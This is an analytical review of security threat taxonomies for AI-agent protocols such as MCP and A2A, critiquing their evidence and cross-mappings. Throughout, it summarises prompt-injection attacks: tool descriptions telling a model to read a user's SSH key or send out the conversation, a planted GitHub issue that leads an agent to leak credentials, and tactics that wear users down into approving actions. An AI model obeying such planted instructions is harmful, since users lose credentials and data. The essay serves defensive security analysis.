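A threat list for one protocol can't show which threats come from that protocol's design and which come with agents in general. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with three protocols that agents use to communicate with one another. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent hand tasks to another, and each agent advertises its abilities in a file called an agent card. Agora lets agents exchange written protocol documents to negotiate how they will communicate. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a decentralised identifier and a cryptographic way to prove that the identifier belongs to it.

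Whereas Shen and colleagues look for things an attacker could do, Anbiaee and colleagues look for security controls that are absent, weak or unenforced. They identify twelve vulnerabilities, four each for the creation, operation and update stages of a system's life. Considering each stage helps reveal problems that are easy to miss when looking at a single tool call, such as credentials that stay valid after an update should have cancelled them. They also count accidents, including configuration errors and mismatched versions, as a source of threats, so their method can cover some failures that involve no adversary.

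They rate each vulnerability in each protocol for likelihood (L) and impact (I), from 1 for low to 3 for high, and multiply the ratings:

R = L × I

Risk is low if the product of the likelihood and severity scores is 1 or 2, medium if it is 3 or 4, and high if it is 6 or 9. A vulnerability that is unlikely (1) but severe (3) is therefore a medium risk. Likelihood is a judgement about the design and the usual conditions of use, and it rises when a control is missing and falls when one is compulsory. Anbiaee and colleagues state that they did not use incident data, because the protocols are new and have few public deployments. A high rating means that a weakness looks easy to exploit, but it does not measure how often anyone has exploited it.

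The comparison is most useful where the protocols differ, as they do on naming. MCP does not require tool names to be unique, and agents in A2A and Agora name themselves, so in all three an impostor can take a trusted name. ANP's identifiers are unique by design, which almost removes the problem. Name spoofing in MCP therefore results from how the protocol identifies tools, and a different design could largely avoid it.

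The February 2026 paper predates MCP-38, but a later version of the paper cites MCP-38 as one of the sources for its list of reported threats, so any agreement between the two lists is only partly independent.

### Turning a gap in the design into a test

Anbiaee and colleagues examined one of their twelve vulnerabilities in more detail. MCP does not require a mechanism to tie a tool to the server providing it. If two servers offer tools with the same name, the client has to choose between them and may pick the wrong one.

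To test this, the researchers set up a payment assistant with two servers, one belonging to an approved payment provider and the other to an attacker. Both servers offered a payment tool with the same name. A trial failed if a payment meant for the approved provider went to the attacker. They ran 100 trials under each condition.

When the client took the first matching tool, it made 100 wrong calls if the attacker's server was listed first and none if the approved server was. When it instead picked the tool whose description best matched the task, it made 100 wrong calls if the attacker's description had the better trust cues and none if the approved provider's did. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose between them at random, it sent 52 of the 100 calls to the attacker.

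These numbers are less informative than they look. A client that always takes the first match gives the same answer every time, so the other 99 trials add nothing, and 52 out of 100 is about what one would expect from a coin toss. The researchers also wrote the selection rules themselves, so the rates don't describe the products that people use. But the experiment does show, without waiting for somebody to lose money, what they intended it to show: the protocol permits a payment to reach the wrong server, and an attacker can cause this without stealing a password or breaking encryption.

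### What a specification does not show

Many flaws are in the code that implements a protocol. The mcp-remote flaw (CVE-2025-6514) came from passing a server's web address to a function that runs system commands, which nothing in the specification calls for. Versions of MCP's TypeScript software development kit before 1.24.0 did not by default protect against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's web address passes a safety check and then switches to a machine inside the victim's network. An analyst can suspect such mistakes from reading the specification, but has to inspect the code to find them.

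A protocol specification also doesn't show the risks that come from deployment. The protocol did not require the broad credentials used in the GitHub demonstration, and it does not make anyone choose "Always Allow". For several of their A2A ratings, Anbiaee and colleagues can only note that the integrity of an agent card depends on who deploys it and how.

Specifications also change, as the removal of sessions in July 2026 showed. A team that works from MCP-38's March list could spend time defending something its system no longer has, and the list omits any threat that the new design introduces. Observed attacks also go out of date, but an incident report has a date and usually a product version, while a category in a taxonomy can look as if it always applies.

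MCP-38 includes command injection, path traversal and DNS rebinding, even though reading the specification alone would not reveal actual instances of them. The summary table helps explain why, since no row has the specification among its primary sources and many rows start from someone else's list. Shen and colleagues describe MCP-03 as mapped from the core risks in an article by the security company Reco AI, and MCP-01 from a type of attacker in an earlier academic taxonomy. They do not record which of the four surfaces each threat came from. The protocol analysis may well have found these threats first, but readers can't trace this, which makes it harder to assess the claim that the method avoids the blind spots of older lists.

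### The evidence filter

After the framework comparison, Shen and colleagues applied a filter. They write that they kept a candidate only if documented evidence showed that somebody had carried out the attack successfully, in a laboratory or in production, and that every remaining category corresponds to a demonstrated attack. They name four kinds of evidence:

- **The CVE database,** represented by the mcp-remote flaw.
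- **Security advisories,** represented by the Docker blog post that retells the GitHub case.
- **Proofs of concept,** represented by MCP Security Bench and by a paper from Guo and colleagues with 31 attacks.
- **Registry observations,** meaning reports of poisoned tool descriptions in Smithery and Glama, two public directories of MCP servers.

The evidence was also meant to add practical details, such as how an attack unfolds and how much damage it does. But two entries give incompatible accounts of the GitHub case, and neither matches the original demonstration by Invariant Labs. The entry for MCP-20 repeats the version with malicious files. In the entry for MCP-17, the attack starts with a malicious web page that tells the agent to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and post them in a GitHub issue.

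### What the 38 rows rest on

The summary table gives primary sources for every threat, so readers can check how far the filter worked. The count below sorts the rows by the strongest evidence cited, first using the summary table alone and then adding the sources cited in each detailed entry's opening description.

| Strongest evidence cited | Summary table | With detailed entries | Threats after both |
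|---|---|---|---|
| CVE in MCP software | 2 | 3 | 07, 31, 37 |
| Demonstrated attack or attack benchmark | 14 | 15 | 02, 05, 10–17, 19–21, 24, 36 |
| MCP's official security guidance | 3 | 5 | 03, 04, 06, 09, 30 |
| Academic taxonomy of MCP threats | 8 | 6 | 01, 18, 25, 27, 29, 35 |
| Framework list or vendor article only | 11 | 9 | 08, 22, 23, 26, 28, 32, 33, 34, 38 |

The detailed entries cite some evidence that the summary table omits. The table lists only official guidance for MCP-31 (DNS rebinding), but the entry adds CVE-2025-66414, the flaw in the TypeScript kit. The entry for MCP-21 (overreliance on the model's own safeguards) adds a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits, in which a tool description contained an instruction for the model to send out the whole conversation once the user said "thank you". The entries for MCP-03 and MCP-09, two of the eleven weakest rows,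 cite official guidance.

That leaves 18 threats with a CVE or a demonstrated attack and 20 without. Official guidance and top-ten lists are good reasons to take a threat seriously, but a warning that something could happen is not evidence that somebody did it. MCP-22 and MCP-23, both about getting users to approve harmful actions, cite only the OWASP agentic list. MCP-28, interception of network traffic, cites only an OWASP list of risks for programming interfaces. Rows like these are also hard to reconcile with the second phase. If the older list fully describes the threat, the threat should not have a new number, and if it doesn't, the list is weak evidence for the new version.

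Shen and colleagues class the Docker post as an advisory, and counting it as one would add four more threats (MCP-08, MCP-26, MCP-32 and MCP-38). For MCP-32, however, they cite the post for the figure that 33% of tools have unrestricted network access, which measures exposure rather than attacks. Even if we accept all four threats and the CVE cited for MCP-30, 15 threats cite none of the sources that the paper names as evidence. No entry cites Smithery or Glama for an observed case, and the reference list gives only the two directories' own addresses.

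The count also includes citations that may not support their categories. Shen and colleagues cite the mcp-remote flaw for MCP-37 (sandbox escape) as well as for command injection. By their description, the flaw lets commands run directly on the user's machine, so there was no sandbox to escape. Conversely, MCP-18 (unauthorised "shadow" servers) cites a post by the firm SOCRadar whose title refers to real attackers using such servers. If the post documents an actual case, MCP-18 belongs near the top of the table, but the entry gives no victim, date or other identifying detail.

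The 20 threats may still all be real. People have intercepted unencrypted network traffic for decades, and there is no reason to think MCP traffic is immune. There may also be evidence that Shen and colleagues did not cite. But the paper does not support the claim that every category has passed an empirical test, because it shows no result for about half of them.

### A flaw from 2007

MCP-30 concerns how programs on the same computer exchange MCP messages. The operating system gives every program numbered input and output channels, called file descriptors, and MCP can use the standard ones to connect a client to a local server. Shen and colleagues warn that another program on the machine might read from or write to these channels. Their entry cites official guidance and CVE-2007-0392, which the reference list describes as a "stdio Descriptor Handling Vulnerability".

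INCIBE's *CVE-2007-0392* (2007), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates from January 2007, almost eighteen years before MCP existed. It describes a flaw in IBM's AIX 5.3 operating system that let a local user gain higher privileges by closing one of the standard channels and then starting a program that had those privileges. However, in a mailing-list reply from the same week, Cicciotti (2007) quotes a statement, apparently from IBM's AIX security team, that AIX was not affected.

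The record has some value as an analogy because it suggests that careless handling of these channels can be dangerous. But the AIX attack closes a channel before a privileged program starts, whereas MCP-30 involves intruding on a channel already in use. The record doesn't show that anyone has attacked an MCP connection this way. Readers who see a CVE number next to an MCP threat will probably assume that it refers to MCP, but this one refers to AIX.

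### The missing rejects

Shen and colleagues do not report how many candidates they started with, how many reached the filter, or which ones it removed. They also do not list the candidates they set aside as already covered by other frameworks.

Readers can't tell how selective the filter was without knowing how many candidates went in and how many failed. The published list of "38 validated threats" would look the same whether 32 of 70 candidates failed or one of 39 did. The filter would have removed most of the weak ideas in the first case, but left the original list almost unchanged in the second.

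Nor can anyone check whether they applied the rule evenly. A reader can look for retained threats with thin evidence, as in the count above, but can't compare them with the rejects. If an OWASP list was enough to keep MCP-34, a rejected candidate may have had evidence just as good. A list of rejects would also let someone reconsider them when new attacks appear. A short appendix with each candidate, the decision and the reason would solve most of this.

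### Microsoft's revision after a year of attacks

Version 1.0 of Microsoft's taxonomy was largely predictive, while the June 2026 revision drew on a year of red teaming. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the original white paper, used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The analysis covered "current and envisaged future" systems, so the team deliberately included failures that nobody had yet seen.

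The revision adds seven failure modes. Microsoft writes that operational data justified including all of them, but the specific support it gives for each varies a good deal.

| Added failure mode | What happens | Specific support |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, server or template brings in harmful instructions | 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework |
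| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | An argument that version 1.0 did not separate the method of attack from its aim |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims permissions it lacks, and another agent believes it | A comparison with a known problem in ordinary software |
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Text or images on the screen carry hidden instructions | The arrival of such agents in production, and unspecified experience |
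| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | Red-team attacks that were highly effective and hard to detect |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A server exploits the trust that the protocol gives it | 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025 |
| Capability disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, prompts or approval rules | Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on it |

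The last row is a good example of what testing can add. In a simple chatbot, a leaked system prompt is mostly an embarrassment, and a designer might reasonably ignore it. The red team found that an agent's leaked system prompt helped them plan the next attack, and that they often got the prompt just by asking.

The red team's findings are limited as evidence too, because red teams tend to find the kinds of failures they look for. Microsoft also does not report how many systems the team tested, how many attacks it tried or how many succeeded, so readers cannot tell what rate a phrase like "very high frequency" describes.

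Microsoft's account of the revision has a gap similar to the one in MCP-38. Microsoft says that the year of testing confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but it doesn't name a falsified prediction or mention any category that the team removed. The falsified predictions would be the most informative part of the exercise, because they would show how far to trust threats predicted from a design.

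### Whether to keep threats that nobody has observed

Microsoft's red team exploited the bypassing of human approval more consistently than any other failure mode. The team wore users down with requests, or split a harmful action into small steps that each looked harmless. Version 1.0 already included this failure mode as a prediction. In MCP-38, the corresponding entries are MCP-22 and MCP-23, which cite only the OWASP agentic list. If Shen and colleagues had applied their filter strictly to the evidence they cite, they would have deleted both entries in March 2026, three months before Microsoft published this finding.

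This is a strong argument for keeping unobserved threats, and there are others. Some attacks leave little trace, so requiring documented cases tends to remove the threats that are hardest to document. MCP-38's last entry covers this problem, since the protocol does not provide an audit trail by default, and Microsoft found that contaminated sessions were hard to detect because no single step looked wrong. Requiring documented cases also fails for new technology. Anbiaee and colleagues found almost no published security analysis of Agora or ANP, so an evidence-only list for those protocols would be nearly empty, and a reader might take that as a sign they are safe. Finally, some defences are easy to build in at the start and hard to add later. Microsoft puts checks on suppliers and on agents' identities in this group.

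The main argument for dropping speculative categories is that they take up attention. Threats are easy to invent, and for every entry on a list, somebody has to write a test, buy a product or explain to an auditor why they did neither. A small company that works through 38 categories in order may spend as long on a speculative one as on prompt injection. Shen and colleagues are right to worry about this. A long list also makes a field look better understood than it is, particularly if invented attacks appear beside real cases in the same format, as they do in MCP-38.

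I find the case for keeping them stronger, partly because the proposed filter doesn't do what its supporters want.

A laboratory demonstration is enough for a threat to pass this test, and demonstrations take little work. Anbiaee and colleagues produced one with two servers and a few selection rules. Whether a threat passes therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher has built the attack, which is only loosely related to whether criminals will use it.

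A simpler solution to the attention problem is to keep each threat on the list and state the evidence beside it. MITRE ATLAS already labels its techniques this way. In MCP-38, tool description poisoning would be labeled "demonstrated" and interception of network traffic "known from other systems". Intrusion on local message channels would be labeled "argued from the design" until somebody demonstrates it against MCP. A company with little time could start with the demonstrated threats, while the designers of a new protocol could read the whole list before their choices become hard to reverse.

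## Mapping categories onto other frameworks

A cross-mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that links the categories of one framework to those of another. A company that has organised its security work around the OWASP agentic list, for example, needs to know which of the 38 threats in MCP-38 its existing categories already include. Shen and colleagues publish a cross-mapping so that security teams can adopt MCP-38 without giving up the lists they know. They also present it as evidence that their taxonomy covers the field. The table works reasonably well as an index, but it is weak evidence of coverage.

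### How to make a mapping

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe the mapping method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses. They wrote it mainly for security requirements and controls but expect it to work for any kind of security content.

The mapper starts by writing down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it links, its direction, and how exhaustive it will be. Almost any two ideas in security are related somehow, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships. The mapper then chooses a way to describe relationships, tries it on a sample of pairs, and asks other experts to review the sample, which reduces the influence of one person's habits. Finally, the mapper works through the remaining pairs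 and gives a reason for each link.

The simplest kind of mapping is a bare link, which shows that two items are related but not how. It works as a pointer to more information or as a first draft. MCP-38 uses bare links in its table, which has a row for each of the twenty OWASP categories and lists the numbers of the related threats without giving reasons.

### Five ways two categories can be related

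NIST also has a more informative mapping style, based on set theory. For threats, one can treat each category as the set of attacks that fit its definition. Two categories, A and B, then have one of five relations.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | What full protection against B implies for A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B contain the same attacks | Full protection |
| Subset | B contains every attack in A, and others | Full protection |
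| Superset | A contains every attack in B, and others | Partial protection |
| Overlap ("intersects with") | They share some attacks, and each has others | Partial protection |
| None | They share no attacks | Nothing |

How two items relate can depend on whether the mapper compares their wording, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out, a distinction made by Scarfone and colleagues. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework each contain a rule about managing identities and credentials. One rule refers to "users" and the other to "individuals", and the order of a few words differs. The rules overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two nouns for the same people.

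Different attacks can have the same result. Somebody who intercepts network traffic (MCP-28) and somebody who tricks an agent into posting a file (MCP-24) may both obtain the same document. A mapping by result would group these attacks together even though they need different defences, while a mapping by mechanism would separate them.

### Three links with three meanings

Three links from MCP-38's table show how much information is missing when a link doesn't say how two categories are related. The relations suggested here are based on comparing MCP-38's entries with the ordinary meaning of the OWASP category names, so a closer reading of OWASP's definitions could change them.

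MCP-19 (direct prompt injection) and MCP-20 (indirect injection) are both linked to LLM01 (prompt injection). MCP-19 therefore looks like a subset of LLM01, so a team that has dealt with MCP-19 has dealt with only part of LLM01.

The link between MCP-09 (traditional web vulnerabilities) and ASI05 (unexpected code execution) is an overlap, because MCP-09 combines cross-site scripting with server-side request forgery. Cross-site scripting runs an attacker's script in a victim's browser, which is a form of unexpected code execution. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker could not reach directly, without needing to run any foreign code.

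MCP-34, in which an attacker reads tool manifests to learn what a target can do, has a link to ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. In the entry's three scenarios, the attacker reads the manifests of servers that nobody has tampered with. Manifests come from suppliers, so the topics are related, but none of the scenarios seems to exploit the supply chain. The relation is probably "none", in which case there should be no link.

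A reader who took every link to mean "subset" would wrongly conclude that a company with good supply chain controls does not need to consider who reads its manifests.

Shen and colleagues call it artificial to put MCP-10 (tool description poisoning) under supply chain compromise in ATT&CK, but their table links MCP-10 only to the supply chain categories of the two OWASP lists. The table does not link it to prompt injection, although the attack plants instructions in text that the model reads.

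### Covered, partial or novel

Shen and colleagues also used cross-mapping to decide which threats to number. They numbered only the candidates they called "novel" or "partial" (described too loosely for MCP), not the "covered" ones, whose mechanism an existing framework fully described.

Under this rule, MCP-19 probably should not have its own number. Prompt injection was already the first entry in the OWASP LLM list. The summary table defines MCP-19 as user-controlled input that directly contains adversarial instructions, and that definition applies equally to a chatbot without MCP.

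Shen and colleagues could reply that the OWASP list covers prompt injection only at a high level, which would make MCP-19 "partial". One of their two reasons for treating it separately is that an injected instruction does more damage when the agent has tools, since the agent can then delete files or send emails rather than just produce embarrassing text. This is true, but the rule is about the attack's mechanism, not its consequences. The greater damage is also possible with any agent that has tools, whatever protocol connects them.

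The other reason is that direct and indirect injection require different detection methods. This is a better argument for splitting LLM01, but the entries don't keep the two apart. One of the three scenarios for direct injection is in fact indirect, because the instructions arrive through a poisoned README file. Both entries also recommend much the same defences, including classifiers that look for injected instructions and treating outside content as untrusted.

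MCP-19 therefore looks like a covered threat that received a number anyway. Including it makes the list more useful, because an engineer checking an MCP system against the list needs to see prompt injection there. But if the list includes covered threats, fewer than 38 of its entries are threats that older frameworks missed or described too loosely. The paper doesn't mark each entry as partial or novel, so readers can't count them.

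### Eight links for three threats with "no analogue"

A recount of the published table gives 44 links from the 38 threats to the OWASP LLM list and 45 to the agentic list. Each threat has one link to each list, except that six have two to the LLM list and seven have two to the agentic list.

The paper nonetheless states that three threats have "no OWASP analogue". They are MCP-16 (the rug pull), MCP-31 (DNS rebinding) and MCP-15, in which an attacker words a tool's description so that the model chooses it over other tools.

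| Threat | Links to the LLM list | Links to the agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-15 | Prompt injection; supply chain | Goal hijack; supply chain |
| MCP-16 | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| MCP-31 | Supply chain | Supply chain |

The paper gives three different accounts of MCP-16. The background section places it in several agentic categories without a precise match, the table places it in one, and the evaluation section reports no counterpart.

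A charitable reading is that Shen and colleagues use "analogue" to mean a category at the same level of detail, and that the links are only partial. In NIST's terms, a threat can be a subset of a broad category without being equal to any category. This fits their complaint that the OWASP lists are too general. A rug pull belongs under supply chain vulnerabilities, since a supplied component becomes malicious, but an engineer wouldn't know from such a broad heading to check whether an approved tool description has changed.

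This reading makes the statement consistent with the table, but it doesn't explain why the paper names only these three threats. The two lists have twenty categories in total, so even if each one exactly matched a different threat, at least 18 of the 38 threats would have no exact counterpart in either list. MCP-16 and MCP-31 also have exactly the same links as MCP-26, supply chain compromise, even though MCP-26 has an obvious OWASP counterpart and the other two supposedly have none.

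If the links are that loose, they also provide less support for the paper's claim about coverage. Shen and colleagues write that every category in both OWASP lists has at least one MCP-38 threat, but some of those links are weak. LLM07, system prompt leakage, is linked only to interception of network traffic and weak transport security. The system prompt normally passes between the host and the model, whereas MCP messages pass between a client and a server, so someone who intercepted those messages would usually see the prompt only if the model had copied it into a tool call. LLM09, misinformation, is linked to organisations trusting the model's own safeguards (MCP-21) and to agents drifting away from their goals (MCP-35). Neither entry is about an agent telling a user something false.

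### Why mapping back to a source is weak validation

Even with better links, the mapping would be a poor test of MCP-38, because Shen and colleagues used both OWASP lists to build it. They compared every candidate with the lists, and 16 of the 38 threats have one of the lists as a primary source. For MCP-23 (consent fatigue), the agentic list is the only primary source, and the summary table maps the threat to ASI09 (human-agent trust exploitation). The evaluation then counts MCP-23 among the threats that cover ASI09, which is unsurprising for a threat drawn from that list.

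Removing those 16 threats leaves three of OWASP's ten LLM categories with no links: vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM08), misinformation (LLM09) and unbounded consumption (LLM10). The other seven and all ten of OWASP's agentic categories keep at least one link, so the coverage doesn't come only from threats taken directly from the lists.

But this is not an independent test either, because the other 22 threats went through the same comparison. Some of the remaining links are also doubtful. ASI09, for instance, would then depend entirely on MCP-03, in which an attacker steals or reuses a session identifier. That attack doesn't require anybody to trust an agent.

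The same problem affects the comparison with MCP Security Bench. Shen and colleagues used the benchmark to make sure that their list included all its attack types, then reported in the evaluation that the list fully covers them. The counts also differ between sections, with 12 attack vectors in the methods and 8 core attacks and 7 mixed ones in the evaluation.

The evaluation also mentions a mapping to three established frameworks, but it names only the two OWASP lists, and the table covers only those. ATT&CK was the third framework in the earlier comparison, but the paper does not include a full mapping to it.

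Mapping a list back to its sources still has some value. An OWASP category with no matching MCP-38 threat would indicate either an omission or a risk that doesn't arise in MCP, and Shen and colleagues could investigate which. But passing this check shows only that they didn't leave out a whole category of their source material.

A better test of MCP-38 would use material that played no part in building it. One candidate is OWASP's new LLM list, which appeared in August 2026, five months after MCP-38. Someone outside the MCP-38 team could decide in advance what counts as a link, map the new list to MCP-38 and report any categories that don't map. This test would be only partly independent, because the new list keeps some categories from the previous edition.

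### How a chain of links goes wrong

Readers often want to compare two frameworks that nobody has mapped to each other. Comparing them through a third can mislead, because A can be linked to B, and B to C, without A being related to C.

MCP-38 can connect the two OWASP lists because its table links threats to entries in both. For example, MCP-06 (poor isolation between customers who share a system) is the only threat linked to LLM08 (vector and embedding weaknesses). Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which software uses to search documents. The table also links MCP-06 to ASI08 (cascading failures), so LLM08 is connected to ASI08 through MCP-06.

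To see why this doesn't follow, suppose that only four attacks existed:

1. An attacker reconstructs a company's private text from its stored embeddings.
2. A customer's search returns another customer's documents because the two share a store of embeddings.
3. A customer puts a poisoned tool manifest into a shared cache, and other customers' agents pick it up.
4. One agent's false output passes through a chain of other agents in the same company, and each builds on it.

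The categories would then contain these attacks:

- LLM08 = {1, 2}
- MCP-06 = {2, 3}
- ASI08 = {3, 4}

LLM08 and MCP-06 share attack 2, and MCP-06 and ASI08 share attack 3, so both links are correct. But LLM08 and ASI08 share no attack in this example, so linking them through MCP-06 is an error. It arises because different attacks in MCP-06 justify the two links. Some real attack may well belong to both OWASP categories, but the two links are not evidence that one does.

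Recording how the categories in each link are related would let readers tell what they can infer from a chain of links, which bare links don't show. If category A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. If A only overlaps B, and B is a subset of C, then A and C share at least the attacks that A and B share. But if A overlaps B and B overlaps C, or if A and C are both subsets of B, nothing follows about how A and C are related. For example, direct and indirect prompt injection both belong to LLM01, but neither is a kind of the other.

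Chains can also miss real connections. In the summary table, MCP-10 corresponds to an attack type that MCP Security Bench calls "prompt injection". But MCP-10 links only to OWASP's supply chain categories, so someone following the chain from the benchmark would reach those and miss OWASP's own category for prompt injection. Software that looks up OWASP codes from MCP-38 numbers would make the same mistake.

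NIST offers a tool that generates such chains automatically, but warns users not to rely on the results. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) gives an example using three NIST publications. Requirement 3.4.1, for protecting sensitive information, links to control CM-8, which links to four items in the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST suggests concentrating on those four items in a manual comparison, which is quicker than reading the whole framework. It describes elements connected this way as only "potentially related", and the inferences as neither verified nor authoritative. The tool's web page, NIST's *Derived Relationship Mapping* (2020), still had this warning after an update in April 2026.

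### A minimum of evidence for each code

Kumar and colleagues had a somewhat different task. They needed to attach OWASP codes to the records in AIR, so they were mapping individual cases rather than categories. For each code, they wrote down the least that a record's sources must show. These are their rules in shortened form:

| Code | What the sources must show |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's aims, decisions or actions |
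| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the privileges it has |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials, delegation, authorisation or inherited privileges |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A component such as a plugin, server, package or model is hostile or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code or a command runs somewhere that should not have allowed it |
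| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored or retrievable context affects the agent's later reasoning or tool use |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, intercepts, replays or alters a message between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies too much on wrong or deceptive output and takes the consequential action |
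| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope |

The main improvement is that a proposed code can be rejected when its conditions aren't met. In the GitHub demonstration, for example, a planted issue redirected the agent, so ASI01 applies. The agent then used legitimate tools unsafely with privileges it already had, so ASI02 applies too. ASI04 does not apply, because the attack worked with trusted tools and no component was hostile. A reader who disagrees can point to the condition they think the sources do or don't meet, which isn't possible with MCP-38's table because it gives no conditions.

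The rules also allow for cases that don't belong in the OWASP list. Kumar and colleagues marked 36 of the 487 records as out of scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in non-generative systems. An out-of-scope label is better than a blank field, which could also mean that nobody had checked. The other 451 records each have one or more codes.

Kumar and colleagues also store the reason for every code, so readers can see where it came from, and publish a list of cases where the rules and the curator chose different main codes. The rules mostly use fields the curator had already completed, and use titles and notes only for evidence those fields don't capture. Of the 451 records, 271 keep at least one code a curator had assigned earlier, 175 have only codes produced by the rules, and 5 have an exception with a stated reason. Kumar and colleagues state that giving every in-scope record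 a code "is not independent validation", which is a more careful conclusion than Shen and colleagues draw from their own full table.

AIR's rules still leave room for disagreement. Its rule for ASI09 requires that a person take the consequential action. When a tired user clicks "Approve" and the agent deletes the files, one reader might count the click as the consequential action and another might count the deletion, so they would disagree about whether ASI09 applies. MCP-38 puts approval fatigue under ASI09 without discussion. The wording of AIR's rules is also Kumar and colleagues' own interpretation of OWASP's categories, so another team could write a different minimum requirement for the same category and get different counts.

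The approach could also improve mappings between taxonomies. Shen and colleagues could write a similar minimum set of conditions for each of their 38 threats, then apply both sets of rules to the same incident records. If every record that met the conditions for MCP-16 (the rug pull) also met those for OWASP's ASI04, but some records met only those for ASI04, that would be some evidence that MCP-16 is a subset of ASI04. If both sets of rules were sound, a single record that met the conditions for MCP-16 but not ASI04 would show that it is not a subset.

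## Double counting across categories and evidence

Categories within one list can overlap, just as categories from different frameworks do. A count can then include the same mechanism several times because it is listed under several numbers, or the same piece of evidence several times because it is cited for several categories. Merging the overlapping categories fixes the first problem, but the second requires better sources.

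### Four numbers for hidden instructions

Four entries in MCP-38 concern instructions hidden in text that the model reads. They differ mainly in where the attacker puts the text.

| Threat | Where the instruction sits | Main remedies | STRIDE category | OWASP links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-10 Tool description poisoning | A tool's description | Clean and review descriptions | Tampering | LLM03; ASI04 |
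| MCP-11 Full schema poisoning | Any field of a tool's schema | Validate strictly, clean all fields | Tampering | LLM04; ASI06 |
| MCP-12 Resource content poisoning | Content that a server provides | Clean content, check hashes, approve sources | Tampering | LLM04; ASI01, ASI06 |
| MCP-20 Indirect prompt injection | Outside data that a tool reads | Clean data, rank sources by trust, track untrusted data | Information disclosure | LLM01, LLM04; ASI01, ASI06 |

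Shen and colleagues' merge and split rules keep candidates separate if they have different mechanisms or need different remedies. The argument for four numbers is therefore that the instructions sit in different fields and that each field needs its own defence, but this argument is only partly sound.

One attack scenario under MCP-10 is titled "Full Schema Poisoning", which is the name of MCP-11. In it, the description of a weather tool's parameter contains an instruction for the model to read the user's private SSH key (a login credential) and append it to the location. The first scenario under MCP-11 steals the same key through the same parameter, but puts the instruction in an unexpected extra field. Strict validation stops the MCP-11 version but not the MCP-10 one, because a parameter is supposed to have a description and the malicious instruction is valid text, so the host has to clean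 it. The remedies depend on whether the field is expected, but Shen and colleagues separate the categories by whether the attack uses the tool's description or the rest of the schema, so an attack through a parameter's description could be counted under both. They also call MCP-11 an extension of MCP-10, yet the two share no OWASP category in the cross-mapping.

MCP-12 and MCP-20 are harder to separate. In the summary table, MCP-12 covers outside content "returned by MCP tools" and MCP-20 covers outside data "consumed through MCP tools". Three of the four examples under MCP-12 (document poisoning, database record poisoning and API response manipulation) reappear under the same names in MCP-20. Every OWASP category linked to MCP-12 is also linked to MCP-20.

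The detailed entry for MCP-12 is narrower, covering only resources, the data that a server offers for reading. A poisoned file therefore falls under MCP-12 if the server offers it as a resource and under MCP-20 if a tool fetches it. The remedies are still much the same, since both entries start with removing instructions from the text and recommend software that detects injection. MCP-12 adds hashes, but these would not help against an attacker who wrote the original document, as in the GitHub demonstration.

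Keeping both numbers on a checklist is still useful, because a developer who filters everything that tools return may forget that resources reach the model by another route. But in a count of threats, the two routes appear as two dangers. A company that installed one good filter for hidden instructions could report that it had dealt with four of the 38 threats, while a company that fixed path traversal could report only one, because path traversal has a single number.

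### Viewpoint and level of detail

Older classifications of software flaws had a similar problem. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) argues that a taxonomy should identify each item uniquely, partly so that people can count the known flaws of each kind and decide where to concentrate their efforts. The paper examines three earlier schemes (PA, RISOS and Aslam's) and shows that two security flaws could each be classified in several ways under each scheme.

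A flaw's class can depend on the classifier's viewpoint. MCP-12's STRIDE category is tampering, which describes what the attacker does to the content, while MCP-20's is information disclosure, which describes what the attacker gets. Sorting the list by STRIDE category would separate the two, even though one poisoned document can fit both.

The number of categories also depends on the level of detail. At a broad level, all four entries share a root cause, because the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. At the level of individual fields, each has its own cause, such as an unchecked description or an unvalidated schema. MCP Security Bench is broader than MCP-38 here, since its prompt injection attack type corresponds to both MCP-10 and MCP-11. Neither level is wrong, but Shen and colleagues' rule for merging candidates with the same root cause doesn't specify which level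 to use, so it can justify one category or four.

### One article in nine rows

The summary table of MCP-38 cites reference 36 in nine of its 38 rows. Seven rows call it "Docker MCP Security" (MCP-07, MCP-08, MCP-17, MCP-26, MCP-32, MCP-37 and MCP-38), and two call it "GitHub MCP Data Heist" (MCP-20 and MCP-24). Both names refer to the same Docker blog post, the first in the series *MCP Horror Stories*. A reader who goes by the names would think the table draws on two sources, a security report and an account of an incident.

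Removing the post from the table would leave MCP-32 (unrestricted network access) with no source. MCP-08, MCP-20, MCP-24 and MCP-26 would have only OWASP lists, and MCP-38 would have only a company's article about its own product. The other three rows would keep stronger support, although the mcp-remote flaw is doubtful evidence for MCP-37. The detailed entries cite some further sources, including MCP Security Bench for MCP-20.

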